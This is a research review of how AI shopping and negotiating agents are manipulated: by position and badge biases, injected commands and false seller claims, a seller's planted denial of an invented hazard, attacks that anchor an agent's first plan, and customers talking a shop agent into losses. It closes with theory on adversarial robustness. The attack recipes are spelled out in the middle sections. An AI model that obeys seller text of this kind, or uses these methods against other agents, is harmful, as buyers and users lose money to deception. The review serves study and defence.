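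They then measured how closely each model's choices matched those of an expected-value maximiser, using a correlation in which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.86 and 1. Four leading conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored below 0.5. People scored only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people are known not to maximise expected value. The conversational models didn't choose much like people either, and the closest match to people's choices was 0.42.

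Among open-weight models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to determine which group a model resembled. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved like the conversational group, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning group. There were only a few such pairs, but they all showed the same pattern.

The conversational models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the two options or described gains as losses. An attacker could exploit this without changing any facts about either option. Changing the order had almost no effect on the reasoning models.

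In another condition, the models saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option instead of its probabilities. The conversational models' choices then moved much further from the expected-value rule, while the leading reasoning models mostly changed little. Ge and colleagues drew the lists at random, but a seller could choose which list to show. If an option wins 10% of the time, about one in eight lists of 20 results will contain no wins, so the seller could make the option look worthless using genuine results.

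Reasoning models' tendency to follow expected value on these gambles doesn't show that they are easy to mug. The smallest probability was 10%, and the researchers supplied the probabilities, so the models didn't have to judge whether they were credible. A model facing a mugger has to estimate for itself how likely the story is, and even if it multiplies correctly, it may assign a probability so low that it refuses.

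### Threats against language-model agents

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person a model is acting for. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spend money spreading damaging rumours about him unless he buys an entry in its directory. The model decides whether he should give in.

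The researchers told the models to act rationally and maximise expected utility, and added that giving in to a threat is sometimes rational. They said the model should always yield when refusing risks overwhelmingly bad consequences and the threat is likely enough to be carried out, but never to threats that are silly, trivial or not credible. They gave examples of each kind.

Oesterheld and colleagues needed such detailed instructions because some models in early tests seemed never to give in. Models also sometimes gave in to pointless threats, which wouldn't hurt the victim if carried out. Even strong models often yielded to these as much as to real threats. The researchers suggest that this reflects the models' training text. When a character in a story threatens to bake nine very salty loaves, the victim usually has a reason to mind. A model that has learned this pattern may treat the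 existence of a threat as evidence that it matters.

An expected-utility maximiser that knew the threat was harmless would ignore it at once. This suggests that an attacker could exploit an agent's prior with anything that has the form of a threat, even if the stake is small or unbelievable. The evidence is informal, because the researchers don't report how often it happened in those early tests. The models they used, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also now several generations old.

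The main experiments tested *surrogate goals*, which are extra goals that users give their agents to draw threats away from what the users care about. For example, the restaurant owner could make his agent care as much about the company burning $100 of its own money as about the company spending $100 on rumours. The company could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refused and the company carried out its threat, the owner would lose nothing.

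For this to work, the agent must respond to the money-burning threat exactly as it would to the original one. Oesterheld and colleagues compared several ways of achieving this:

- Simple prompting: explain the surrogate goal and ask the model to adopt it.
- Fine-tuning: train the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- Three separate steps: the model first detects whether the scenario contains a money-burning threat, then rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally, in a fresh conversation, responds to the rewritten version.

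Fine-tuning and the three-step method both matched the agent's original behaviour far better than simple prompting did. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody threatened to burn it, the method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the fine-tuned model. The three-step method worked less reliably with GPT-3.5, which often refused to do the rewriting, leaving only 55 of the 101 scenarios to test.

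A surrogate goal limits the damage when someone carries out a threat, but it leaves the agent as easy to coerce as before. The agent would still pay Yudkowsky's mugger five dollars. The threatener must also believe that the agent has the new goal, or he will keep threatening what the user cares about.

### When does a calculation govern an action?

A model can calculate an expected value correctly without acting on it. In one case, 23 models worked out that the St. Petersburg game had infinite expected value but offered only a modest sum to play. Expected value governs an agent's actions only if its choices change when the stakes or probabilities do, in the direction and at roughly the point that the calculation implies. If such an agent has an unbounded utility function and rejects a promise that it thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being kept, some larger promise at the same odds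 must change its mind.

On the simple gambles that Ge and colleagues used, the reasoning models nearly meet this standard. The bids for the St. Petersburg game don't meet it, since most models gave full weight to million-dollar prizes in the shortened game and apparently ignored them in the full one. The threat experiments can't show whether models meet it, because the instruction to dismiss threats that aren't credible works like a probability cut-off. A model that followed it would refuse Pascal's mugger however large his threat, while an agent that maximizes expected utility might have to pay.

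None of these three research groups reports making a model an offer like the mugger's, in which a speaker it has every reason to disbelieve promises an astronomical reward or threatens an astronomical harm. Models' low bids in a famous puzzle are weak evidence that a model would refuse such an offer, because the bids were no longer low when the researchers shortened the game.

The model's own habits also matter less if developers build the expected-value calculation into the program around it. The program might ask the model to estimate each option's payoff and probability, then multiply the two and carry out the option with the highest product. Expected value would then determine what the agent does, even if the model on its own would never have bid more than $20. A mugger would only have to get a large enough number into the payoff estimate.

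## How can sellers steer AI agents that choose products?

Sellers can influence a shopping agent without the enormous promises that a Pascal's mugger makes. Several research groups have measured this influence in mock marketplaces. Some simulated sellers lied to the agent or gave it orders, but others sold more because they had a better position on the page, replied faster or made a true statement.

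### Position, price and badges

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displays eight Amazon products of one type in two rows of four. The agent looks at a screenshot and picks a product that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product types, from toothpaste to washing machines. On every page they shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigned badges at random. A product's quality therefore could not explain why the agent picked it more often in one position, or with one badge, than another.

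They then fitted a standard model of choice. Each product j has a score U(j), which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. The agent picks it with probability

P(j) = exp(U(j)) / Σ exp(U(k))

where the sum covers all eight products. Suppose an agent picks a product 10% of the time, so that the odds are 1 to 9. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.897 to the score. That multiplies the odds by 6.67 and raises the probability to 42.6%. The table shows what the estimates imply for other changes to a product that starts at 10%.

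| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The researchers assigned the badges at random, so the badges carried no information. Even so, a seller who received an "Overall Pick" badge could have raised his price by 138% and stayed just as attractive to Gemini. Like the agent that trusted the "trusted seller" badge, these agents relied on an expectation that may be reasonable in a real shop, where the platform's badge might be good evidence of quality.

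A product's position on the page is much weaker evidence. If all eight products were identical, the estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns, and Gemini the two on the right. A seller would therefore have to know which model the agent used, and an update could change which positions that model preferred. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

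Advertising can still pay, even though the agents were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag. When an advertisement moves a product from the bottom row to the top, the product's share of Claude Sonnet 4's choices rises from 10% to about 25%, even with the tag. With Gemini, the tag almost cancels the benefit of the higher position, and the share rises only to about 11%.

A seller with a slightly better product can't rely on an agent to choose it. Allouah and colleagues tested models on pages of listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better listing in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. In similar tests with one cheaper listing, some models identified the lower price but treated it as a display error.

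Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce its effect, and giving them a plain text list instead of a screenshot didn't remove it. The program that runs the model could do more by showing it the products in several random orders and combining its choices, so that no seller always has the best position. This would multiply the cost of running the model for each purchase, and it wouldn't reduce the effect of badges. To judge a badge, the agent needs to know who awards it and on what grounds.

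### Rewriting an honest listing

Allouah and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite one seller's product title to appeal to the shopping agent. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They compared 200 purchases made with the old title to 200 made with the new one, with the products in the same shuffled positions both times.

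On average, the product's share of sales rose by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. The change was statistically significant in only six of the 24 combinations of product type and buyer, with gains of between 9 and 23.6 points in those six. For a leather desk pad, the rewriter suggested mentioning its size and putting "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the start. The pad's share rose by 21.8 points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer.

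The agent may have overvalued the desk pad after this change, or the new title may have helped it notice features that a typical buyer would want. The product was the same, so the agent must have misjudged it either before or after the rewrite.

Wording would matter less if the agent first filled in the same table of facts for every product, including size, material and price, and then chose from the table alone. Sellers would still decide which facts to publish. The gains from rewriting a title might also shrink if every seller did it, but the researchers didn't test this because they changed only one listing at a time.

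### False claims and injected commands

Sellers in a second simulated market had more ways to cheat. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put AI agents on both sides of the market, with one shopping for each customer and another answering for each business. A customer might want empanadas and a fruit drink from a restaurant with free parking. Her agent searches for restaurants, sends messages to some of them, receives offers and pays for one. Her gain is

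U = V × F − P

Here V is the value of the order to her, P is the price, and F is 1 if she gets everything she asked for, including the parking, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the usual price of the items. If the meal usually costs $15 and she pays $14, she gains $16 at a suitable restaurant and loses $14 at one without parking.

Bansal and colleagues then wrote dishonest descriptions for businesses to use. Some made false claims, such as awards the business had never won, fabricated reviews, or food-poisoning scares about its rivals. Others contained injected commands, either a plain instruction to choose the business or a stronger one, disguised as an emergency alert, to avoid its competitors.

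Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these manipulations almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the emergency alert had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. The older GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injected commands often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. False awards and popularity claims also won it extra payments, especially from the two small models.

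These results are more encouraging than those of Tang and colleagues, whose false popularity claim misled even Gemini 3 Pro and affected GPT-4o more than a command did. Here, commands did the most damage. The wording and the task evidently matter. Bansal and colleagues' agents had to find particular items and facilities at the lowest price, and an award is irrelevant to those criteria. Such claims have more chance to influence the choice when a customer merely asks for a good restaurant.

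Commands and false claims also need different defences. Developers can train a model to give text from a business less authority than the user's instructions, which helps against commands. For a claim such as an award, somebody has to check with the organisation that grants it. The marketplace could do this once for each business, which would be less work than having every customer's agent repeat the check. The emergency alert calls for both defences because it combined commands with false claims about competitors.

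### The fastest reply usually wins

A business in this market could also win by answering quickly. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and they rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10- to 30-fold. In the mildest case it was 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 accepting the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the lies and the commands, accepted the first offer every time in some tests.

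The order of the search results mattered much less. When the researchers listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose the first, second and third about equally often. But GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the top-left product in Allouah and colleagues' shop, so a test of order effects in one marketplace may not predict a model's behaviour in another.

An agent that takes the first offer may have judged it correctly and stopped looking. The customer loses nothing if the other offers are no better. But if the first restaurant to reply charges $16 and a slower one would have charged $12 for the same meal, she loses $4.

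Another of the experiments suggests that such losses occur. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that compared offers carefully should not do worse with more offers. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor offer.

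The marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together in random order. If the marketplace doesn't do this, a developer could at least stop the agent from paying until it has received several offers or waited for a set time.

### A true denial of an invented danger

Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, devised a method that needs no false statement in the listing, no command and no criticism of a competitor. It works as follows:

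1. The seller invents a substance and adds a sentence to his listing which says, truthfully, that the product does not contain it.
2. The shopping agent doesn't recognise the name and searches the web for it.
3. The search returns pages that the seller has planted. They describe the substance as harmful, and warn that a product may contain it unless the label says otherwise.
4. The agent recommends the product with the denial and marks down the others.

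At every step the agent behaves as its developers intended. They want it to look up things it doesn't know, protect its user from harm and give a clear recommendation. Davidson and colleagues call this an on-policy attack because the agent never departs from the policy it learned in training.

The planted warning also makes the agent more likely to assume the worst about sellers who don't mention the substance. Competing sellers have never heard of it, because it doesn't exist, so their silence isn't evidence about their products.

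To test the method, the researchers asked models to rank seven items, one of which carried the denial. They ran 250 trials for each model in each of four domains: beauty products, food supplements, job postings and holiday rentals. The trials combined five invented names, five versions of the warning and ten sets of listings. They measured how often the item with the denial ranked in the top two, and compared this with its rank without the denial.

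The researchers supplied the warning themselves as a simulated search result, so the experiment doesn't show that planted pages would appear in a real search. They argue that such pages probably would, since no other pages mention an invented name. The table shows how often the item reached the top two when it was in the middle of the list, averaged over eight models. Random ranking would put it there 29% of the time.

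| Domain | Denial alone | Denial, with the warning as a search result | Denial, with the warning in the user's message before the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The denial alone had little effect in most cases. The warning had the strongest effect in the user's own message, but a seller can't normally put it there. As a search result, it had a moderate effect on average, but models differed. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro promoted the item in most domains, while GPT-5.4, its smaller version, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tended to rank it about the same as without the denial, or lower.

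A separate test let the models decide whether to search. Claude models readily looked up the invented names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often did too, so the models that the warning swayed were also likely to find it. More reasoning generally made models search more often but did little to stop the warning from influencing them once they had it.

The models that did not promote the item had rarely recognized the trick. OpenAI's models mostly omitted the denial from their explanations, though GPT-5.4 once called it "confusing rather than reassuring". The same habit might lead them to overlook a real safety warning. Several models misread the denial in the rental listings because the invented terms sounded like tenant protections, so being "not subject to" one made a listing seem worse.

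### Recognising a fabrication without discounting it

When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly whether an invented concept was real, most models called it fake in 62% to 95% of trials based on the denial alone. When asked about the warning, every model except Grok 4.1 Fast identified it as fake at least 98% of the time. Yet the models seldom raised suspicion while ranking products. Claude Opus 4.8 raised it most consistently, but in every domain it identified the manipulation in 10% or fewer of the explanations that followed a search result. In one case it called the warning fabricated and still promoted the item.

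Part of this could be ordinary caution. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the warning is true, and that if it is, the competing products all contain the substance and the harm would cost the user $500. The denial is then worth $5 to the user, which is enough to decide between similar products. Nobody has shown that the models reason this way, and their explanations may not reflect how they choose. About 30% of the explanations that mentioned the invented concept implied a change in rank that disagreed with the actual change.

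The obvious remedy is for agents to distrust names they don't recognise. To test this, the researchers asked models to score how real various names seemed. They measured how well the scores separated real names from invented ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

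The models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for long-established names, between 0.66 and 0.93 for names that first appeared in 2023, and between 0.56 and 0.71 for names that first appeared after January 2026, when the models' training data had ended. An agent that distrusted every unfamiliar name would therefore dismiss many real ingredients and new laws. The models' success with the direct questions is also less impressive given this result, since they might have called many genuine new names fake too.

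In principle, an agent would do better to check the source of the warning by looking for reports of the danger from anyone unconnected with the planted pages. Davidson and colleagues think, however, that doing this thoroughly for every search would take too many resources. The listings themselves sometimes allow an easier check. Every beauty product came with a full list of ingredients, and Claude Opus 4.8 consulted these lists in 60% of its responses. The lists showed that none of the products contained the substance, but the model often still gave the seller credit for guaranteeing its absence. The agent also needs a rule to give no credit for a guarantee when the evidence shows that all the products are equally safe.

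Marketplaces could also forbid the practice. Davidson and colleagues surveyed the rules of 15 platforms, including Amazon, LinkedIn and Airbnb. All of them require sellers to describe their offers truthfully, and the denial meets that requirement. Some also ban hidden text and irrelevant keywords, but none prohibits content designed to steer an AI agent. The researchers recommend adding such a rule and enforcing it with spot checks, because testing what every listing might lead an agent to search for would be too expensive.

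### First plans that outlast the evidence

An agent that keeps gathering evidence before it decides might recover from a misleading listing. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning*, found that most of the recovery happens early, if it happens at all. They studied agents that review material from outsiders, such as product descriptions, résumés and loan applications. Each agent makes a plan, looks something up with a tool, revises the plan based on the result, and repeats this until it decides.

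The researchers gave agents 112 tasks in which the outsider's material pushed them towards a bad decision and their tools could supply evidence against it. They tested four agent designs, all running on GPT-5.1, against three existing attacks, which included injected commands and subtler changes of wording. Some of these agents also criticised their own plans or consulted independent sources. In the first round, the new evidence led agents to correct 46% of the misdirected plans. They corrected only 13% of the remaining plans in the second round and 7% of those still left in the third. About 44% of the misdirected plans therefore survived all three rounds.

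Zang and colleagues blocked the correction in one round at a time to check whether the later rounds had done worse only because they received the harder cases. Blocking it in the first round raised the attacks' success rate by 29.9 percentage points, compared with 9.0 points in the second and 3.8 in the third. They also introduced the same misleading material at different times, with the same number of rounds left to correct it. It succeeded 43.5% of the time when the agent saw it before planning, and 29.9% when it arrived after the third round. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to the same evidence would reach the same posterior in any order.

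A mild bias in the first plan led to more successful attacks than a strong one. When the researchers wrote that plan themselves, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time if it was neutral, 45.1% if it leaned slightly towards the attacker's goal, and 37.4% if it strongly favoured that goal and largely ignored the reasons against it. Evidence from the tools probably exposed the strong bias more easily because that plan conflicted so plainly with the task.

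Zang and colleagues used these findings to design an attack. It learns from trial runs what kind of material will bias the agent's first plan, look natural in the task and hold up against the evidence the agent is likely to find. Across six agent designs and five language models, the attack succeeded 76.1% of the time when the attacker could try it on the target system a limited number of times, and 72.0% when the attacker could practise only on a stand-in.

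Seeing a record of its earlier thinking makes an agent more likely to stick with a bad plan. When the researchers showed the agent only the task and the previous round, the success rate of the existing attacks fell from 43.5% to 30.7%. Replacing the parts of the record that supported the attacker with neutral text lowered it to 27.2%. The attacks succeeded more often, 58.8% of the time, when the tools returned no contrary evidence. A developer could therefore have the agent look for independent evidence before it reads the seller's description, or ask a fresh copy of the model to judge the evidence without seeing the first plan. Zang and colleagues report that their own defence reduced their new attack's success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

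### Customers who outtalked a shopkeeper

In one trial with a real shop, the AI agent was instead the seller, and people tried to take advantage of it. For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to VentureBeat's *Can AI run a physical shop?*, the store was a small refrigerator of drinks and snacks with an iPad for payment.

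The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but customers talked it into excessive discounts. Anthropic later recalled that mischievous employees had goaded it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run a vending business.

In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent better tools and opened shops in New York and London. The Decoder reported that the business became profitable but that people could still manipulate the agent. Other sales more than covered any bad deals, so the profit doesn't show that those deals had stopped. Many of the customers worked for Anthropic and enjoyed testing the agent's limits, so neither phase shows how often ordinary customers would try such tricks.

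The laboratory attacks relied on prepared text, whereas these customers could keep talking until an argument worked. The shop could easily prevent some of the resulting losses without a more sceptical model. Its software could reject any price below what the shop had paid its supplier, a figure customers can't change by arguing, even if the agent had agreed to the sale.

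## What does robustness mean when it depends on which inputs arrive?

The AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office served customers who enjoyed testing its limits. The same agent might have earned more in an office where nobody argued about prices. An agent's record depends partly on the inputs it received, so calling it robust means little without specifying which inputs may change and by how much.

### Three measures of loss

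Let L(π, x) be the loss when an agent with policy π receives input x. For an image classifier, the loss is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. For a buyer, it is the money lost, with a gain counted as a negative loss. Let D be the input distribution, where D(x) is how often x occurs.

Average loss is what an ordinary test estimates. It weights the loss on each input by how often that input occurs:

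Average(π, D) = Σ D(x) × L(π, x)

Worst-case loss allows an attacker to alter each input after it arrives. B(x) is the set of altered versions that the attacker may substitute for x, and he picks the one that does the most harm:

Worst(π, D) = Σ D(x) × max L(π, x′), over all x′ in B(x)

The accuracy of image classifiers "under attack" is based on this measure, where B(x) contains every picture whose pixels are all within a small distance of the original's. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the usual test, which searches for the worst picture by taking repeated small steps that increase the loss without leaving B(x). The search may miss the worst picture and make the network look more robust than it is.

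A third measure leaves each input as it is and changes how often each one occurs. It is the highest average loss on any distribution Q that lies within a distance r of D:

Nearby(π, D) = max Average(π, Q), over all Q within r of D

The earth mover's distance is one way to measure that distance. If we picture each distribution as a set of piles of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. If the distance between an honest offer and a dishonest one is 1, replacing 10% of all offers with dishonest ones moves the distribution by 0.1.

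### One buyer in a changing market

Take the $1 item that is worth $5 if the seller is honest and nothing if he is not, and an agent that buys it from every seller who offers it. When a share h of these offers are honest, the agent's average gain is

5h − 1 dollars per offer

The same agent gains $3.995 per offer in a market where 99.9% of offers are honest, breaks even where 20% are, and loses 50 cents per offer where 10% are.

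The agent's robustness depends on the measure. Suppose an attacker may reword any listing but can't change whether the seller is honest. This agent buys regardless of what the listing says, so its worst-case gain is still $3.995. It is perfectly robust by the standard used for image classifiers. But if up to 10% of all offers may change from honest to dishonest, its average gain can fall to $3.495, and by another five cents for every further percentage point.

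An agent that reads the listings carefully might have the opposite weakness, doing well when the share of cheats rises and badly when the cheats write better listings. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) observes that a set of permitted changes to a picture can be defined by a formula, while robustness to distribution shift is a vaguer notion that covers any change that preserves the picture's meaning.

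Improving one kind of robustness can make another worse. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers. On photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, the classifiers lost a larger share of their accuracy than ordinary networks. They relied more on features such as the background, which usually go with the right answer but don't determine it. When a shift left those associations intact, the adversarially trained networks had no such disadvantage. A shopping agent trained to ignore clever wording might rely more on a marketplace's badge, and its choices might then suffer more when the marketplace starts selling the badge.

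### The same pictures with more contrast

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that when the input distribution changes, an agent can become much more or less robust even if it is retrained from scratch on the new inputs by the same method.

Ding and colleagues made several versions of two standard image datasets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they pushed pixel values towards 0 or 1, which they called saturation. At level 16, for example, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes about 0.91. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are already nearly black and white, they either rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 or blurred the edges. People could still recognise the images. For each version, Ding and colleagues trained one network normally and another adversarially, then tested both on new images from the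 same version. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 in the photographs and 0.3 in the digits.

| Pictures | Ordinary network, unaltered pictures | Adversarially trained, unaltered pictures | Adversarially trained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower contrast | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
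| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |

An ordinary network was about equally accurate on every version of the photographs. Under attack, accuracy ranged from 33.0% to 79.4% across the versions, so testing a training method on a different version would have given a very different impression of it. Changing the brightness of the photographs, as a different camera setting might, also changed the robustness that the method achieved.

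A task that is harder for an ordinary network can be easier to defend. When Ding and colleagues reduced pictures of clothing to outlines, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

The cause is not clear. Saturation leaves the attacker less room to change a pixel within the range of 0 to 1, but letting attacks go outside that range made almost no difference. Saturation also moves pictures of different categories further apart, and robustness tended to rise with that distance. Yet black-and-white digits were still easier to defend than blurred ones after being rescaled so that their categories were no further apart. Larger networks and more training pictures helped only up to a point with the digits, though more pictures might have helped further with the photographs.

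These results are for a network trained anew on each version. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) instead trained networks on several kinds of picture and tested whether they stayed robust on a kind they hadn't trained on. Much of the robustness carried over, but how similar the new pictures looked to the old ones was a poor guide to how much.

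These studies did not test shopping agents, but if the pattern holds for them, a marketplace could make agents easier to defend by changing the form of its listings, perhaps replacing free text with a few fixed fields.

### Can the data make robustness impossible?

Perfect classifiers for two different tasks can differ greatly in how well they resist attack. Ding and colleagues give an example using pictures in which every pixel is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. In one task, the category depends only on whether the first pixel is above ½. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 succeeds only when the first pixel is already within 8/255 of ½, which happens about 6% of the time.

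In the other task, the category depends on whether the *sum* of all the pixels is above half its maximum. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and when they are random, their sum has a standard deviation of 16. The attacker can shift the sum by 96 by moving every pixel slightly in the same direction, so almost every picture is vulnerable. In both tasks, the perfect classifier makes mistakes only when somebody attacks it.

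For pictures spread evenly over all possible pixel values, they also prove a limit that holds however the categories are arranged. It applies to any classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. The argument for ten equally common categories is as follows:

1. Pick one category, such as "cat". The other nine categories together make up 90% of all possible pictures.
2. Add every picture that lies within a distance of 0.5 of those nine categories. A theorem about high-dimensional cubes says that the enlarged set covers at least 99.4% of all pictures.
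3. At most 0.6% of all pictures are therefore cats that an attacker can't turn into something else by moving them 0.5.
4. The same is true of every category, so at most about 6% of pictures are safe, and an attacker can fool the classifier on at least 94%.

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. A distance of 0.5 is tiny for a picture of CIFAR-10's size. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel by little more than two of the 256 brightness levels. The distance between two random pictures is typically about 23.

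Real photographs are nothing like evenly spread random pixels, and Ding and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. They trained a network on the black-and-white digits whose error rate was provably at most 3% under any permitted attack. On the original digits, the same training method could only guarantee an error rate of at most 37.7%.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if a large share of the data's probability falls in a small part of the space of possible inputs. Natural photographs seem to meet this condition, since Salvatore and colleagues found that photographs of one category vary substantially in only about ten directions.

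In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how much the spread of the data can explain the vulnerability of real classifiers. A classifier that makes some mistakes is also vulnerable on every picture close enough to one of them, so they looked for a set of mistakes with as few close neighbours as possible. In CIFAR-10, they found a set containing 14% of the pictures that grew to only 29% when they added every picture within 8/255 of it. A leading robust network of the time got about 13% of unaltered pictures wrong and 53% wrong under attack, so the spread of the data alone does not explain its error rate under attack.

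Better networks have since closed much of that gap. Mahloujifar and colleagues also found a set with 5.9% of the pictures that grew to 18%. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison gets 6.4% of unaltered pictures wrong and 24.7% under attack. The estimates don't show that any training method could reach 18%, because a suitable set of mistakes may exist even if no network can learn to make only those mistakes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that such limits depend on how the pictures are labelled, which the earlier estimates left out.

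### What a clean record proves

Suppose a designer tests the $1 buyer on 3,000 offers and every seller is honest. If one seller in a thousand were dishonest, the chance of 3,000 honest offers would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The designer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.1% of sellers are dishonest and that the agent gains at least $3.995 per offer.

The calculation is valid for offers drawn in the same way as the 3,000. If dishonest sellers hear about an agent that buys everything, the next 3,000 offers will come from a different distribution, and the test provides no evidence about them.

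Random testing is also a slow way to find rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that it takes at least N trials to show that an agent fails less than once in N trials on average. In their example, if one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million accident-free miles, a car company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to find out whether its car was worth selling.

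They then showed how much faster a deliberate search finds failures. Their agent controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from a given starting posture. With random starting postures, it typically fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so it would have passed a test of 3,000 attempts 97% of the time. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often during training, and Uesato and colleagues used those falls to train a network to predict which starting postures were risky. For each attempt, they drew many postures at random and tested the agent on the one the network rated riskiest. Across five agents, this found a fall after a median of 33 attempts. In a driving simulator, the method reduced the median from 1,000 attempts to five.

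The random test could also have drawn every posture they tried. An attacker who can choose the posture can therefore raise the agent's failure rate from one in 110,000 to roughly one in 33 without inventing new ones, just as a seller's opponent can pick out honest listings that an agent already overvalues. The search depends on the final agent failing in the same kinds of situation as its earlier versions. If training replaced the old weaknesses with new ones, the earlier falls would be a poor guide to where the final agent fails.

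A tester can still use a search like this to estimate the ordinary failure rate. If he picks a certain posture 100 times as often as it naturally occurs, he counts each fall from it as one-hundredth of a fall. The corrected rate applies when postures occur naturally, not when an attacker chooses them. A flaw that meets Casper's condition of subtlety, doing little harm in typical situations, could go undetected through any number of clean tests.

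Published defences have usually turned out weaker than first reported when researchers tested them with stronger attacks or attacks adapted to the defence. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports this for image classifiers, and KataGo's defences are an example in Go.

### When the offers respond to the buyer

So far, D has been something that happens to the agent. But cheats come to a buyer *because* it buys. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the distribution they are judged on. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. They write the distribution as a function of the model, so that what matters is

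Average(π, D(π))

which is the average loss of a policy on the inputs that this policy brings about. An attack can be seen as a case of this too, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), because the attacker changes his input in response to the model.

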